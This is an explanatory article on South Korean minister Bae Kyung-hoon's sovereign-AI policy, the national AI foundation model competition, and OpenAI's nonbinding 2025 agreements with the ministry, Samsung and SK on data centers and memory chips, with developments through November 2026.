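# Bae Kyung-hoon's dealings with OpenAI and other foreign AI firms

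## Who is Bae Kyung-hoon, and what does he mean by sovereign AI?

Bae Kyung-hoon (born 1976) is a South Korean AI researcher who ran LG's AI laboratory before he became minister of science and ICT in July 2025. His ministry covers science, telecoms and AI. He argues that Korea needs sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run and control without depending on foreign companies or governments. On 1 October 2025 his ministry signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. The memorandum is a written statement of planned cooperation, which normally has no legal force. But he also sponsors Korean AI models that are meant to rival those of companies such as OpenAI.

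Bae studied electronics and computer vision at Kwangwoon University in Seoul, where he earned his doctorate, and worked in research at SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, from 2011 to 2016. He then moved to LG, and in December 2020 he became the first head of LG AI Research. There he oversaw the development of the Exaone family of large language models, as Asia Business Daily noted on his nomination. One of these, Exaone 3.5, was the only Korean entry among the notable models in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyunghoon, Minister of Science Nominee* (2025). President Lee Jae Myung, who had campaigned on making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, nominated him in June 2025. Bae was the first of Lee's 19 ministerial nominees to take office, on 16 July. He gained the rank of deputy prime minister on 1 October (Asia Business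 Daily, *In Line with the Lee Jaemyung Administration's AI Strategy*, 2025), the day of the OpenAI memorandum. No science minister had held that rank for 17 years.

### Four things a country may want to own

"Sovereign AI" can refer to ownership of the model, the data, the chips or the data centers, and a country can own one without the others.

The model is the set of trained parameters, together with the know-how to train a better one. Data means the text, images and recordings developers use to train a model, and whatever ministries, hospitals and companies enter into it once it is running. The chips are mostly GPUs, the processors developers use to train AI models, and most of those come from the American company Nvidia. Korean firms such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI make NPUs, chips designed only for AI. Data centers are the buildings, power supply and machines for training and running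 models, and their location largely determines which country's courts and police have authority over them.

Most real arrangements mix domestic and foreign control. A Korean laboratory that trains a model on leased Nvidia processors owns the model but depends on a foreign company for the chips. If an American company runs its own model in a data center near Seoul, the data may stay in Korea, but the company still sets the price and decides who may use the model. A Korean hospital can also download a foreign open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are available to anyone, and run it on its own servers without sending data abroad. The foreign developer can't switch off that copy, but it does decide whether to release another model.

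On 25 June 2025, shortly after Bae's nomination, reporters asked him what sovereign AI meant. He said that competition had become global and that a Korean model had to hold up by global standards. He declined to define sovereign AI as a model specialized for the Korean language, Asia Business Daily reported, because he thought language barriers between models were no longer a problem. He also wanted models for fields in which Korea is already strong, such as manufacturing and medicine, that would be good enough to use outside Korea.

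Ha Jung-woo, a presidential secretary in the same government, had long promoted sovereign AI in a different sense, as AI that understands a nation's language, culture, institutions and values. Bizhankook illustrated this idea with foreign models that label the East Sea the "Sea of Japan". A fairly modest model with a thorough knowledge of Korea could satisfy Ha's definition, but Bae's requires a model that can compete with the best American and Chinese ones. Building one costs far more, and the work has to be repeated every few months.

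A week into the job, Bae visited a data center run by the internet company Naver in the city of Sejong. According to Financial News (2025), he said there that Korea had to use its own technology in defense and security, which made domestic data centers important. He worried most about price, because Korea might have the technology and still lose to cheap foreign alternatives. During the visit, he described sovereign AI as the technical capability to provide global services with Korean technology. This definition concerns what Korea can do, so a country could meet it while still buying from abroad.

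### The hearing of July 2025

Bae made his longest case for sovereign AI on 14 July 2025, at his confirmation hearing before the National Assembly's science and ICT committee. He told lawmakers that without it, Korea would have no weapon in a fast-changing contest for global supremacy. He said it should exist "by this year or next year", according to the translated Financial News article *Candidate for Minister Baek Kyung-hoon* (2025). (Machine translations of Korean news often garble his surname.) He added that Korea would have to respond flexibly because AI changes so quickly.

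Bae acknowledged that Korea was mostly using Nvidia GPUs and said it needed to work out quickly how to develop Korean NPUs. In the same hearing, he promised to secure more advanced GPUs and to build a national AI computing center without delay. In practice, this meant buying foreign chips now and hoping to replace some later, which is hard to avoid for anyone who wants a competitive model within eighteen months.

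He said little about working with foreign firms. Asia Business Daily's *Confirmation Hearing Ends After 9 Hours*, the fuller account, reports that he argued Korea should not rely *solely* on foreign AI, which leaves plenty of room for partial reliance. The only foreign company whose business he discussed in that account was Google, which had asked to export high-precision map data of Korea. The US Trade Representative considered the issue a trade barrier and was pressing Seoul on it. Bae saw both benefits and harms for industry and promised to proceed cautiously, with national security and "information sovereignty" in mind. Neither newspaper reported any remark about a partnership with OpenAI or another foreign AI developer. He also said that developers, including Korean ones, should pay a fair price for training data, and that the government should step in where it could secure data collectively.

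### The national AI foundation model project

The main instrument for all this was the national AI foundation model project, a government competition to build large general-purpose AI models. Bae inherited it from his predecessor, Yoo Sang-im, who had presented a plan for developing a world-class model to the National AI Committee on 20 February 2025. That plan, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), cited the shock of the Chinese model DeepSeek and put Korea at least a year behind the United States. BMBWF's *CV Kyunghoon BAE Minister of Science and ICT Korea* (2026), a biography on an Austrian government site, lists Bae as a fellow of the same committee in 2024.

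The ministry opened the competition on 20 June 2025, a few days before Lee nominated Bae. Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works* reported that the target was at least 95 percent of the performance of leading global models released within the previous six months. The target would therefore rise with every American or Chinese release. It was also inexact, because the ministry planned to judge the teams by several methods, including benchmarks, contests before the public and experts, safety checks and a count of the models that others had derived from theirs. Even on a single benchmark, 95 percent of the leader's score is a loose measure of closeness. If the leader answers 90 percent of the questions correctly, a model that answers 85.5 percent correctly meets the target but makes 45 percent more mistakes.

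Fifteen consortia applied. The ministry cut them to ten based on their written applications, then to five on 4 August, by which time Bae was minister (Choi, 2025, *Korea picks 5 top teams to lead national AI development*). Kakao and KT, two of Korea's best-known technology companies, were not selected. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams* lists every member of the five consortia, some of which had a dozen organizations.

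| Lead organization | Some of its partners | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | Twelve Labs, Seoul National University, KAIST | One "omni" model for text, images, audio and video |
| Upstage | Nota, Flitto, Vuno | "Solar WBL", with over 10 million users within three years |
| SK Telecom | Krafton, 42dot, Rebellions | AI agents for the public and for industry |
| NC AI | Korea University, ETRI, POSCO DX | A model with 200 billion parameters, plus versions for particular industries |
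| LG AI Research | LG Uplus, LG CNS, FuriosaAI | "K-Exaone", at more than 100 percent of the top models' performance |

The ministry praised all five for building their models "from scratch", according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected...* (2025). This means training a model from the beginning instead of adapting one that somebody else has trained. It is a demanding standard, but it applies only to the model and not to the other three parts. Naver's consortium included Twelve Labs, a US-based startup, and the state lent out Nvidia processors.

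State support came to about 200 billion won, which The Korea Times (2025) converts to $136 million. Most of it, 157.6 billion won, was for leasing GPUs from private owners until mid-2026, after which the ministry planned to use processors the government was buying. Upstage, NC AI and LG were each to get either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100. SK Telecom and Naver got none at first, because the ministry had chosen them to supply the leased GPUs. The state also offered 10 billion won of jointly purchased data, 20 billion won worth of broadcast video and 2.8 billion won for each team's own datasets. It offered money to recruit researchers from overseas too, which only Upstage requested.

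The newsletter SemiAnalysis describes the design as a tournament. The government would evaluate the teams every six months from December 2025, dropping one each time and moving the resources to the rest, until two were left in 2027. Those two could expect more than 1,000 GPUs each. The ministry also wanted the models to be open so that other companies could use them commercially, and the terms it offered depended on how open a team was willing to be. The original design did not last, and by September 2026 the government was reviewing the project's whole direction, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

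Bae had run LG AI Research until that summer, so LG's place among the five raised the question of a conflict of interest. Reporters had asked him about this on 25 June, before LG applied. He replied that no single company could create an AI ecosystem, that companies would have to cooperate widely and that he would look at the situation as a whole. He added that he owned no Korean shares, including LG's. At the hearing he also faced criticism for staying on as head of the laboratory after his nomination. He answered that he had asked to resign, that LG had recorded his departure as of 30 June and that he had received his severance pay.

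These answers cover his financial ties but not whether he would stand aside from decisions about his former colleagues, and he did not offer to in the reported remarks. The coverage shows no sign that he intervened for LG, whose record with Exaone made it a natural pick under any minister. LG's high marks from an expert panel caused a dispute in August 2026. Critics in *LG Corp. Ranks First in Expert Evaluations by Dokpamo* (Kim, 2026) mentioned conflicts of interest in the choice of evaluators but did not bring up Bae's past.

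### Why build what one can buy?

President Lee defended sovereign AI against the objection that Korea can already buy excellent AI from abroad on 20 June 2025, the day the competition opened, at a meeting with business leaders in Ulsan. He said that calling sovereign AI a waste because ChatGPT exists was like telling Koreans to stop farming because Vietnam has plenty of rice. Financial News' *Is it like saying we shouldn't farm because Vietnam has rice?* (2025) interpreted this as a point about dependency, since a country that relied on foreign AI could end up at the supplier's mercy even if the AI was cheap and effective.

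The comparison with rice works best for an interruption in supply. A country that has given up its paddies cannot quickly replant them when the exporter stops selling, and a country without AI engineers would be in much the same position. The comparison works less well for quality, because expensive Korean rice still feeds people, whereas companies have little reason to use a Korean model that is more expensive and clearly worse than a foreign one. Bae came close to conceding this when he raised his worry about price in Sejong.

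Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, made a fuller case against the project in Herald Business in early 2026. She argued that anyone can run an open model locally without data flowing back to its developer or the developer's country, which removes most of the national security argument for building one's own. She added that a Korean model would need continual investment to keep up with the leading models. She preferred small models trained on Korean language, culture and law, along with research into energy efficiency and the testing of AI systems.

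Hickok gave the 200 billion won as $73.5 billion, more than 500 times the real figure, and asked whether one language model could justify spending that much. At $136 million her objection is much weaker, and one could as easily ask whether the budget was large enough for the target. The argument about open models does not depend on the figure. It is strong on data but less so on know-how, because downloading a model teaches a country little about how to train the next one. Hickok acknowledged that some people defend the project on those grounds, as a way to keep top engineers in Korea. She also wanted Korea to have enough capability to avoid complete dependence on any single foreign provider. That is close to what Bae told the National Assembly, but they differ over how good a Korean model has to be to provide that protection.

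## What did OpenAI and Korea agree in October 2025, and what was Bae's part?

### OpenAI's arrival in Korea

OpenAI entered Korea through a partnership with a private company, Kakao, five months before Bae became minister. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the agreement in Seoul on 4 February 2025. Kakao, which owns a messaging service, an online bank and the country's largest taxi-hailing app, would use ChatGPT in new AI services. The Chinese model DeepSeek had just unsettled the industry, and AFP's *OpenAI partners with one of South Korea's tech giants* (2025) presented the trip as a search for allies. Altman also discussed memory chips with Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK hynix makes them.

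On 26 May Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, announced that the company had set up a Korean legal entity and would soon open an office in Seoul. The aim, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *OpenAI to open office in Seoul* (2025), was to work more closely with Korean policymakers, companies, developers and researchers on AI infrastructure. Kwon also met Lee Jae Myung that month, while Lee was still a presidential candidate.

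The office, OpenAI's third in Asia and twelfth worldwide, opened on 10 September. Korea already had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States, as The Korea Herald's *Partnerships with Samsung, SK and Kakao in focus* noted. Kwon said that OpenAI wanted to be a partner in Korea's "AI transformation", and that the country was well placed to achieve "AI sovereignty" because it had everything from chips to eager consumers. When reporters asked whether OpenAI might join the national AI computing center that Bae had promised in July, Kwon left the possibility open, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Discusses Investment Ties with Major Korean Conglomerate Leaders*.

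The new office had no head until 29 September, when OpenAI appointed Kim Kyung-hoon, who had run Google Korea since 2021. Jie (2025), in *OpenAI names ex-chief of Google Korea to head Korean unit*, reported that Kim would be in charge of partnerships and expanding the use of OpenAI's products.

Bae's ministry had some contact with the company by then. On 11 September, the day after the opening, its AI policy director, Gong Jin-ho, attended a symposium at Seoul National University, which had signed a research agreement with OpenAI that morning. Kwon thanked Gong from the stage, according to the transcript in OpenAI's *Future of AI*. Five members of the National Assembly also attended. Bae's name does not appear in the opening speeches or in The Korea Herald's report on the new office.

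### The agreements of 1 October

Altman was back in Seoul on 1 October, when OpenAI signed agreements with the Ministry of Science and ICT and with companies of the Samsung and SK groups. All the agreements concerned Stargate, OpenAI's program for building very large AI data centers with partner companies. President Trump had unveiled Stargate in January as a $500 billion American project whose partners included the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025).

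OpenAI (2025) announced the Korean agreements together. In *Samsung, SK join Altman's Stargate AI chip project*, Jie (2025) identified the type of document each company had signed.

| Korean party | Document | Planned cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Science and ICT | Memorandum of understanding | Look for data center opportunities outside the Seoul area; cooperate in five fields |
| Samsung Electronics | Letter of intent | Supply memory chips for Stargate |
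| Samsung SDS, Samsung C&T, Samsung Heavy Industries | The same letter of intent | Develop data centers, including floating ones |
| SK hynix | Letter of intent | Supply memory chips for Stargate |
| SK Telecom | Memorandum of understanding | Develop a data center in southwestern Korea |

In a letter of intent, companies state that they mean to negotiate a deal. Like a memorandum, it normally does not oblige anyone to buy, sell or build anything.

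The ministry listed five fields of cooperation under its memorandum with OpenAI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and OpenAI Sign MOU*: balanced regional development of the Korean AI industry, wider use of AI in the public sector, joint projects to train AI specialists, support for startups, and help for Korean firms seeking to join Stargate. OpenAI described the memorandum more narrowly, as an agreement "to evaluate opportunities" for AI data centers outside the Seoul metropolitan area. The two descriptions are compatible if the ministry mainly had data centers in mind for regional development.

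Son (2025), in *OpenAI to build 2 data centers in South Korea*, called the memorandum nonbinding. Its reported contents would be hard to enforce anyway, because a promise to evaluate opportunities requires nothing beyond the evaluation. Neither the ministry's list nor OpenAI's summary contains a budget, a deadline or a site. They also omit what Korea would pay for OpenAI's models, where OpenAI would keep Korean data and whether it would share any know-how, although Bae had voiced concern about price and "information sovereignty" that summer. The public-sector field does not specify whether government offices would use ChatGPT or a Korean model.

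The memorandum may have mattered more as political cover for the companies. According to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips to OpenAI*, OpenAI's data center partnerships with Samsung SDS and SK Telecom were based on the memorandum. SK Group also described its agreement as part of a "government-backed collaboration".

Four Samsung companies signed a single letter of intent. Samsung Electronics would help meet OpenAI's demand for memory. Samsung SDS, the group's IT company, entered what Samsung (2025) called a "potential partnership" to design, build and run data centers. SDS also signed an agreement that lets it resell ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, to Korean businesses. This was the most concrete result of the day, because SDS could start selling without waiting for anything to be built.

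The construction and trading company Samsung C&T and the shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries would work with OpenAI on floating data centers. These need no land and are cheaper to cool, but Samsung acknowledged that they were still rare because they are technically complex. OpenAI wrote that the agreement with the three companies was about additional capacity in Korea, but the floating data center was more likely to go abroad, according to Financial News' *Samsung and SK, Korea's Top Two Conglomerates, Become Twin Engines* (2025).

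Chey and Altman met at SK's headquarters to sign a letter of intent covering memory from SK hynix and a memorandum between SK Telecom and OpenAI. The two companies agreed in the memorandum to collaborate on a data center in the southwest, as part of the Korean data center plans called "Stargate Korea". It would be SK's second large AI data center with an American partner. In June the group had agreed to build one with Amazon Web Services in the southeastern city of Ulsan, at a cost of 7 trillion won.

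OpenAI's *AI in South Korea*, published on 23 October 2025, described the agreements of 1 October as the company's first country-level partnership in the Asia-Pacific region. It still described OpenAI, the ministry and their partners as "exploring" data centers.

### The 900,000 wafers

Most of the headlines were about memory, and in particular about a number of wafer starts. A wafer is a silicon disc that a factory cuts into many chips, and chipmakers measure output by wafer starts, the number of discs that enter production each month. These wafers are for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Manufacturers stack some DRAM chips to make HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which moves data faster and which AI processors need beside them.

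The parties all cited a figure of 900,000 wafers but described it differently. OpenAI wrote that Samsung and SK hynix planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". Samsung said OpenAI's needs were "projected to reach up to" that level and that it would contribute toward meeting them. SK Group said SK hynix would set up production capable of meeting OpenAI's demand for HBM, up to 900,000 wafers a month (DIGITIMES, *SK Group partners with OpenAI to advance global AI infrastructure*, 2025). Kim Yong-beom, President Lee's chief policy adviser, told reporters that OpenAI was seeking to order 900,000 wafers in 2029, according to Reuters.

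Taken literally, Kim's figure of 900,000 wafers for the whole of 2029 is a twelfth of the others. It comes to 75,000 a month, whereas the others give 900,000 a month, or 10.8 million a year. The monthly figure is almost certainly right, since OpenAI and both chipmakers put it in writing. Maeil Business Newspaper reported up to 900,000 wafers a month "by 2029", so Kim may have been giving the year in which OpenAI expected to need that many. Samsung and SK were both describing OpenAI's total demand, which they would share, so their figures can't be added together.

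SK Group said that 900,000 wafers a month was more than double the industry's HBM capacity, which would put that capacity below 450,000. But the comparison fits only if OpenAI wants nothing but HBM, and OpenAI and Samsung referred to DRAM in general. The number is less extreme as a share of all DRAM, but still large. Maeil Business Newspaper put world production at about 1.5 million wafers a month, so OpenAI would take 60 percent. The research firm TechInsights expected 2.25 million in 2025, which lowers the share to 40 percent, according to DIGITIMES's *OpenAI's massive memory deal with Samsung and SK Hynix*. Chey spoke of half the world's memory chips.

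The same DIGITIMES article gives estimated output of 600,000 to 650,000 wafers a month for Samsung and about 500,000 for SK hynix. At those rates, the two companies would have to give OpenAI roughly four-fifths of their output or build many new production lines.

None of this amounts to a purchase contract, which would fix the product, price, quantity and delivery dates. The companies announced a maximum quantity but no minimum, and SK Group added that the two sides had yet to settle "specific supply volumes". OpenAI's production target was a plan for factories that belong to other companies. The demand that Samsung cited was a projection that could change. Even in Kim's account, OpenAI was only "seeking" to place an order.

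DIGITIMES reported that analysts in Seoul thought the volume unrealistic in the near term, and that one industry source took it as OpenAI's outlook for the next five to ten years. The letters cost OpenAI very little, but chipmakers that planned for the full volume would have to start paying for factories years before any orders arrived. Samsung and SK hynix still had good reason to sign, because OpenAI was offering to deal with them directly. They usually sell HBM to chip companies such as Nvidia, which build it into their processors.

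### Two data centers and 20 megawatts

OpenAI, Samsung and SK did not say how large the Korean data centers would be. The figure of 20 megawatts comes from Kim's briefing. Reuters wrote that OpenAI planned joint ventures with Samsung and SK hynix to build two data centers "with an initial capacity of 20 megawatts", which could mean 20 each or 20 together. Son reported 20 megawatts in Pohang, on the east coast, and another 20 in South Jeolla Province, in the southwest. A total of 40 megawatts is more likely, because Son's account is more specific.

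A top-end AI processor needs very roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so 20 megawatts would run about 10,000 of them. That is about twenty times the 512 B200 chips offered to a single team in the national AI foundation model project. A 20-megawatt project is still small for a company with a $500 billion building program, though the word "initial" suggests that OpenAI might expand it.

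Kim's briefing is also the source for the joint ventures. In their own announcements, the companies wrote only of exploring and collaborating, which is a much weaker commitment. In a joint venture, the Korean partners would invest capital and own part of the data center, so Korea would have a say over the building and the machines, though not over OpenAI's models. Son named Samsung Electronics and SK hynix as the partners, but Maeil Business Newspaper named Samsung SDS and SK Telecom, which fits the signed documents better.

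Kim also said South Korea was open to helping finance Stargate if needed. Reuters reported no amount or conditions. The government had already pledged a growth fund of 150 trillion won ($107 billion) to make Korea one of the top three AI powers, so it had money to offer.

Kim also hinted at loosening the rule that separates industrial from financial capital, which restricts how far industrial groups may own banks and other financial companies. Son described the rule as a curb on the power of the conglomerates. Maeil Business Newspaper reported a similar hint from President Lee, and industry insiders took this to mean that the government might deregulate boldly to help Samsung and SK pay for new chip production. Neither Kim nor Lee announced a change, but the government was already talking about loosening one of its main restraints on the country's largest companies on the basis of non-binding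 letters.

### Who did what

Bae's documented part in the events of 1 October is a statement in his ministry's announcement. He said that the memorandum would "accelerate the national AI transformation" through work with a leading global AI company and raise the competitiveness of Korea's AI industry. His quoted remarks do not include the term "sovereign AI", which he had spent the summer defending. Altman used the term that day when he told President Lee that he hoped they could "jointly support the goal of sovereign AI", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee: "I Am a Paid ChatGPT Subscriber"*.

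It is unclear whether Bae signed the memorandum himself. OpenAI and The Asia Business Daily both name the ministry as the party but do not say who signed. Ministers usually approve their ministries' agreements with foreign companies, so he presumably at least approved it.

There is no good evidence that Bae attended the meeting with Altman at the presidential office either. OpenAI lists the participants as President Lee, Altman, Chey and Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong (also known as Jay Y. Lee). A Financial News photograph of the meeting also shows Kim Yong-beom, and the caption names nobody else. Bae could have been in the room but out of the frame, though an official list would normally include a deputy prime minister who attended.

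President Lee was the public face of the deal. He hosted the meeting and told Altman that he was a paying ChatGPT subscriber. He praised the letter of intent on memory as a "mutually beneficial partnership" and said he hoped for more exports and jobs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets Sam Altman*.

Kim explained the details to the press and made the clearest claim that the government had influenced the terms. He said it had persuaded OpenAI to put the data centers in regions far from Seoul. Bae's ministry may well have helped, since regional development is the first of the five fields in its memorandum, but Kim credited the administration as a whole. He also said Google was in early talks with Korea about AI infrastructure.

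The chip agreements owed more to the companies' chairmen than to Bae. Chey had met Altman several times since 2023, and Lee Jae-yong had discussed Stargate with Altman and SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, earlier in 2025. Bae had been in office for only eleven weeks, while the companies had been discussing memory for months or years, so they didn't need him to introduce them. His ministry had more to offer on data centers, where OpenAI was looking for sites and official support. It continued those talks at a lower level on 23 October, when Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung met Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, to discuss how to follow up on the memorandum, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung of Science and ICT Discusses AI Data Center*.

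## What has come of the OpenAI agreements?

By mid-November 2026 the agreements had led to wider use of ChatGPT in Korea and several more memorandums, but no data center. OpenAI, Samsung and SK had not announced a final site for one, and neither chipmaker had announced a binding order for memory. Accounts of the follow-up hardly mention Bae. His vice minister, the president and the companies did most of the talking.

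### What each side asked for in October 2025

Three weeks after signing the memorandum, the ministry was pressing OpenAI to move faster. On 23 October 2025, Ryu Jemyung, the second vice minister, met Chris Lehane of OpenAI in Seoul. Lehane's delegation said that Korea had the talent, power supply, political will and industrial demand to become a regional AI hub. Ryu then asked OpenAI to give the Korean data center priority in its global plans and to "expedite consultations" with SK and Samsung, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Has Strong Potential to Become an AI Hub*. The newspaper did not report that OpenAI offered a site or date in return.

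Lehane was in Seoul for the release of *AI in South Korea*, OpenAI's "Economic Blueprint" for the country. OpenAI recommended a "dual-track strategy" in which Korea would keep developing its own models while also adopting frontier models, the world's most capable at a given time, from foreign developers. It proposed reserving areas tied to national security for Korean technology and starting foreign partnerships in small businesses, healthcare and education.

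OpenAI wanted the government to digitize non-sensitive public records, clarify the rules on consent and pseudonymized data, and set up shared data platforms for each sector. It also asked for more data centers, legal definitions in line with those of other countries, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. The Blueprint proposed incentives for small firms to adopt AI and mentioned Singapore, which subsidizes access to Microsoft's AI tools for more than 1,000 small and medium-sized firms. For schools, it proposed a training academy for teachers and agreements between local governments and frontier developers.

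Better public data would help Korean developers as much as OpenAI, but the subsidies could enlarge OpenAI's market at public expense. The Blueprint called existing frontier products the most viable option for small firms and rural areas, but did not compare them with Korean or open-weight models, which might be cheaper. It promised "positive spillovers" in return, such as expertise in running large data centers, but these depended on somebody building the data centers.

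The Blueprint mentions Bae once, describing the Stargate partnership as closely aligned with his remarks about developing AI that businesses around the world would adopt. The headline of the article OpenAI cites for this is about Bae's hope of making Korea a top-three AI power with an independent model. That is weak support for the claim, since the partnership has Korean companies supplying memory for an American developer's models.

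### The delay of Stargate Korea

By March 2026, SK's preferred site for its data center with OpenAI was Advanced District 3, a research and development zone that belongs to the city of Gwangju's technology cluster but lies in neighboring Jangseong, in the southwest. SK liked the infrastructure there and the local government was keen, according to 박 (2026), in *SK-오픈AI 합작 데이터센터 부지 '광주 첨단지구' 유력*. SK had offered OpenAI several sites, including this one, and was waiting for an answer, although the ministry had asked OpenAI to speed up the talks.

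OpenAI had still not announced a choice by 9 September, when Kim Kyung-hoon, the head of OpenAI Korea, held a press conference for the office's first anniversary. Kim said Stargate Korea was taking much longer than expected. AI had advanced so quickly, Kim said, that OpenAI now needed somewhat different data centers from those it had imagined in October 2025, and the partners were adjusting their plans. Talks were continuing and Kim hoped to have good news soon, according to 안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려"*.

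Kim did not explain how the requirements had changed, but the change was probably in size. The president's office had described data centers with an initial capacity of 20 megawatts. By the summer of 2026, Korean companies were planning sites many times larger.

| Data center | Companies | Planned capacity | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Korea, southwest | OpenAI, SK | 20 megawatts at first | Under discussion |
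| Stargate Korea, Pohang | OpenAI, Samsung | 20 megawatts at first | Under discussion |
| Gumi | Samsung SDS | 60 megawatts, expandable to 120 | Under construction |
| Ulsan | SK, Amazon | 100 megawatts originally, nearly 900 in current plans | Under construction |
| Donghae | GS Group | 2,400 megawatts in two phases | Construction starting |

On 11 September, two days after Kim's press conference, SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said that the planned expansion of the Ulsan data center had "almost come all the way to 900 megawatts" and that SK hoped to announce it soon (Lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). That is 45 times the initial capacity of one OpenAI site. The comparison slightly overstates Ulsan's size, because SK was still negotiating most of the 900 megawatts with technology companies. But SK and Amazon are already building the original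 100-megawatt project and plan to open it in the second half of 2027.

The practical minimum for training the largest models from scratch is a single cluster of about a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), according to 이 (2026), *韓, AIDC 체급 키웠다...기가와트급 글로벌 경쟁 '첫발'*. If that is right, 20 megawatts is far too little for training OpenAI's next models, though it could still be useful for inference, the work of answering users' requests. Kim said OpenAI was discussing inference with several Korean infrastructure companies so that it could process Korean users' requests inside the country. If OpenAI can rent that capacity from existing operators, it has less reason to build its own small data center.

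OpenAI's finances may be another cause. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reports that when Altman returned to Korea in the autumn, he needed to raise billions for infrastructure while investors were demanding clearer returns. Cost is less likely to have stopped the Korean partners, since Samsung SDS budgeted 427.3 billion won (about $320 million) for Gumi, which is three times the size of one planned OpenAI site.

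Meanwhile, OpenAI was finding capacity elsewhere in Asia. ServerNews' *Firmus развернёт для OpenAI ИИ ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) reported that OpenAI had signed a multi-year agreement with the Australian company Firmus to become the main customer of two data centers in Malaysia. The Russian site's headline described the Korean project as "paused". That is stronger than what Kim said, though outsiders would have difficulty telling a pause from a slow negotiation.

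SK had found other partners. On 24 July, at an AI summit that the Korean government organized in San Francisco, SK Telecom secured priority access to Nvidia's latest processors for up to 2 gigawatts of data centers. It also agreed to work with OpenAI's rival Anthropic on gigawatt-scale projects in Korea and to expand its partnership with Amazon. *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms* (Nam, 2026) put the value of the Korean companies' partnerships at $950 billion. Its subheading listed Broadcom, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic as the American partners, but not OpenAI.

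On 3 August the Ministry of Science and ICT held a groundbreaking ceremony in Haenam, in the southwest, for the National AI Computing Center, which Bae had promised at his confirmation hearing. The project reached construction before OpenAI's data center in the same region. Bae said at the ceremony that the center would help Korea compete in every layer of AI technology and become a model of balanced regional development. It will provide computing power for Korean research and industry, and will include an area for testing Korean AI chips. A consortium led by Samsung SDS, the only bidder, is to finish it by 2028 and offer some computing power from 2027. OpenAI is not among the consortium's named members, although in September 2025 Jason Kwon had left open the possibility of joining.

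News from October and November showed no change in the status of OpenAI's agreements. Samsung SDS started building a data center in Gumi for Samsung companies and outside customers, according to *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi* (Nam, 2026). Gumi is in the same province as Pohang, but the published summary of the project does not mention OpenAI. On 10 November, *한국이 AI 데이터센터 명당?* (김, 2026), a survey of foreign companies' data center plans in Korea, still listed OpenAI as in talks with Samsung and SK. On 28 November, President Lee attended the groundbreaking for the Donghae data center, a project worth up to 120 trillion won, according to *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (The Korea Times, 2026). GS Group plans to open the first half of that site in 2029.

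### Memory: many meetings, no announced contract

The letters of intent on memory had not led to any announced supply contract by November 2026. Jie described the 900,000 wafers a month as "a production target, not a binding order".

The summit in San Francisco had been an obvious occasion for one. Altman met President Lee one-on-one on 24 July, then discussed HBM and DRAM with Chey and other SK executives. OpenAI had scheduled a meeting with Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, at its headquarters the next morning. According to Han's *Sam Altman* (2026), the agenda also included advanced foundry services, or making chips that other companies design. Samsung later confirmed that Altman and Lee Jae-yong had met there in July, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼突访韩国会见三星SK高管 为星际之门锁定HBM产能* (2026). Han's account of the meetings does not mention Bae.

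In September Kim spoke of "joint production and research" with Samsung on OpenAI's next generation of chips, which sounded like a new foundry deal. A day later OpenAI said Kim had meant the existing relationship, including the letter of intent, and that it had "nothing new to announce", according to KSL's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*. OpenAI had designed its first chip, Jalapeno, with Broadcom and had chosen Samsung's Taiwanese competitor TSMC to make it.

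Altman returned to Korea on 30 October for the first time in a year, after postponing a trip planned for June. His delegation included OpenAI's vice president for hardware, Richard Ho, according to 박 (2026), in *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화*. Altman met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with Chey and managers from SK hynix and SK Telecom. The Korean press assumed that they discussed HBM and the data center, but SK did not disclose the topics. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reported that Samsung described its part as an AI seminar for executives and that neither company announced a new memory deal.

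By then OpenAI was in a weaker bargaining position than in 2025. Samsung had sold all the HBM it expected to make in 2027. SK hynix considered its production through 2029 effectively accounted for. Its head of HBM sales said customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. The research firm TrendForce expected the average price of HBM to rise by 121 percent in 2027, partly because buyers were moving to a more expensive generation. The 2025 letters probably gave OpenAI little protection against the shortage or the price increases.

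A confidential contract is possible, because SK hynix's figure combined firm orders with volumes still under negotiation, and Samsung refuses to discuss its customers. OpenAI also gets HBM indirectly, inside Nvidia's processors. But an order near 900,000 wafers a month would require huge new factories and would be hard to hide from the two chipmakers' shareholders.

### ChatGPT, public bodies and cybersecurity

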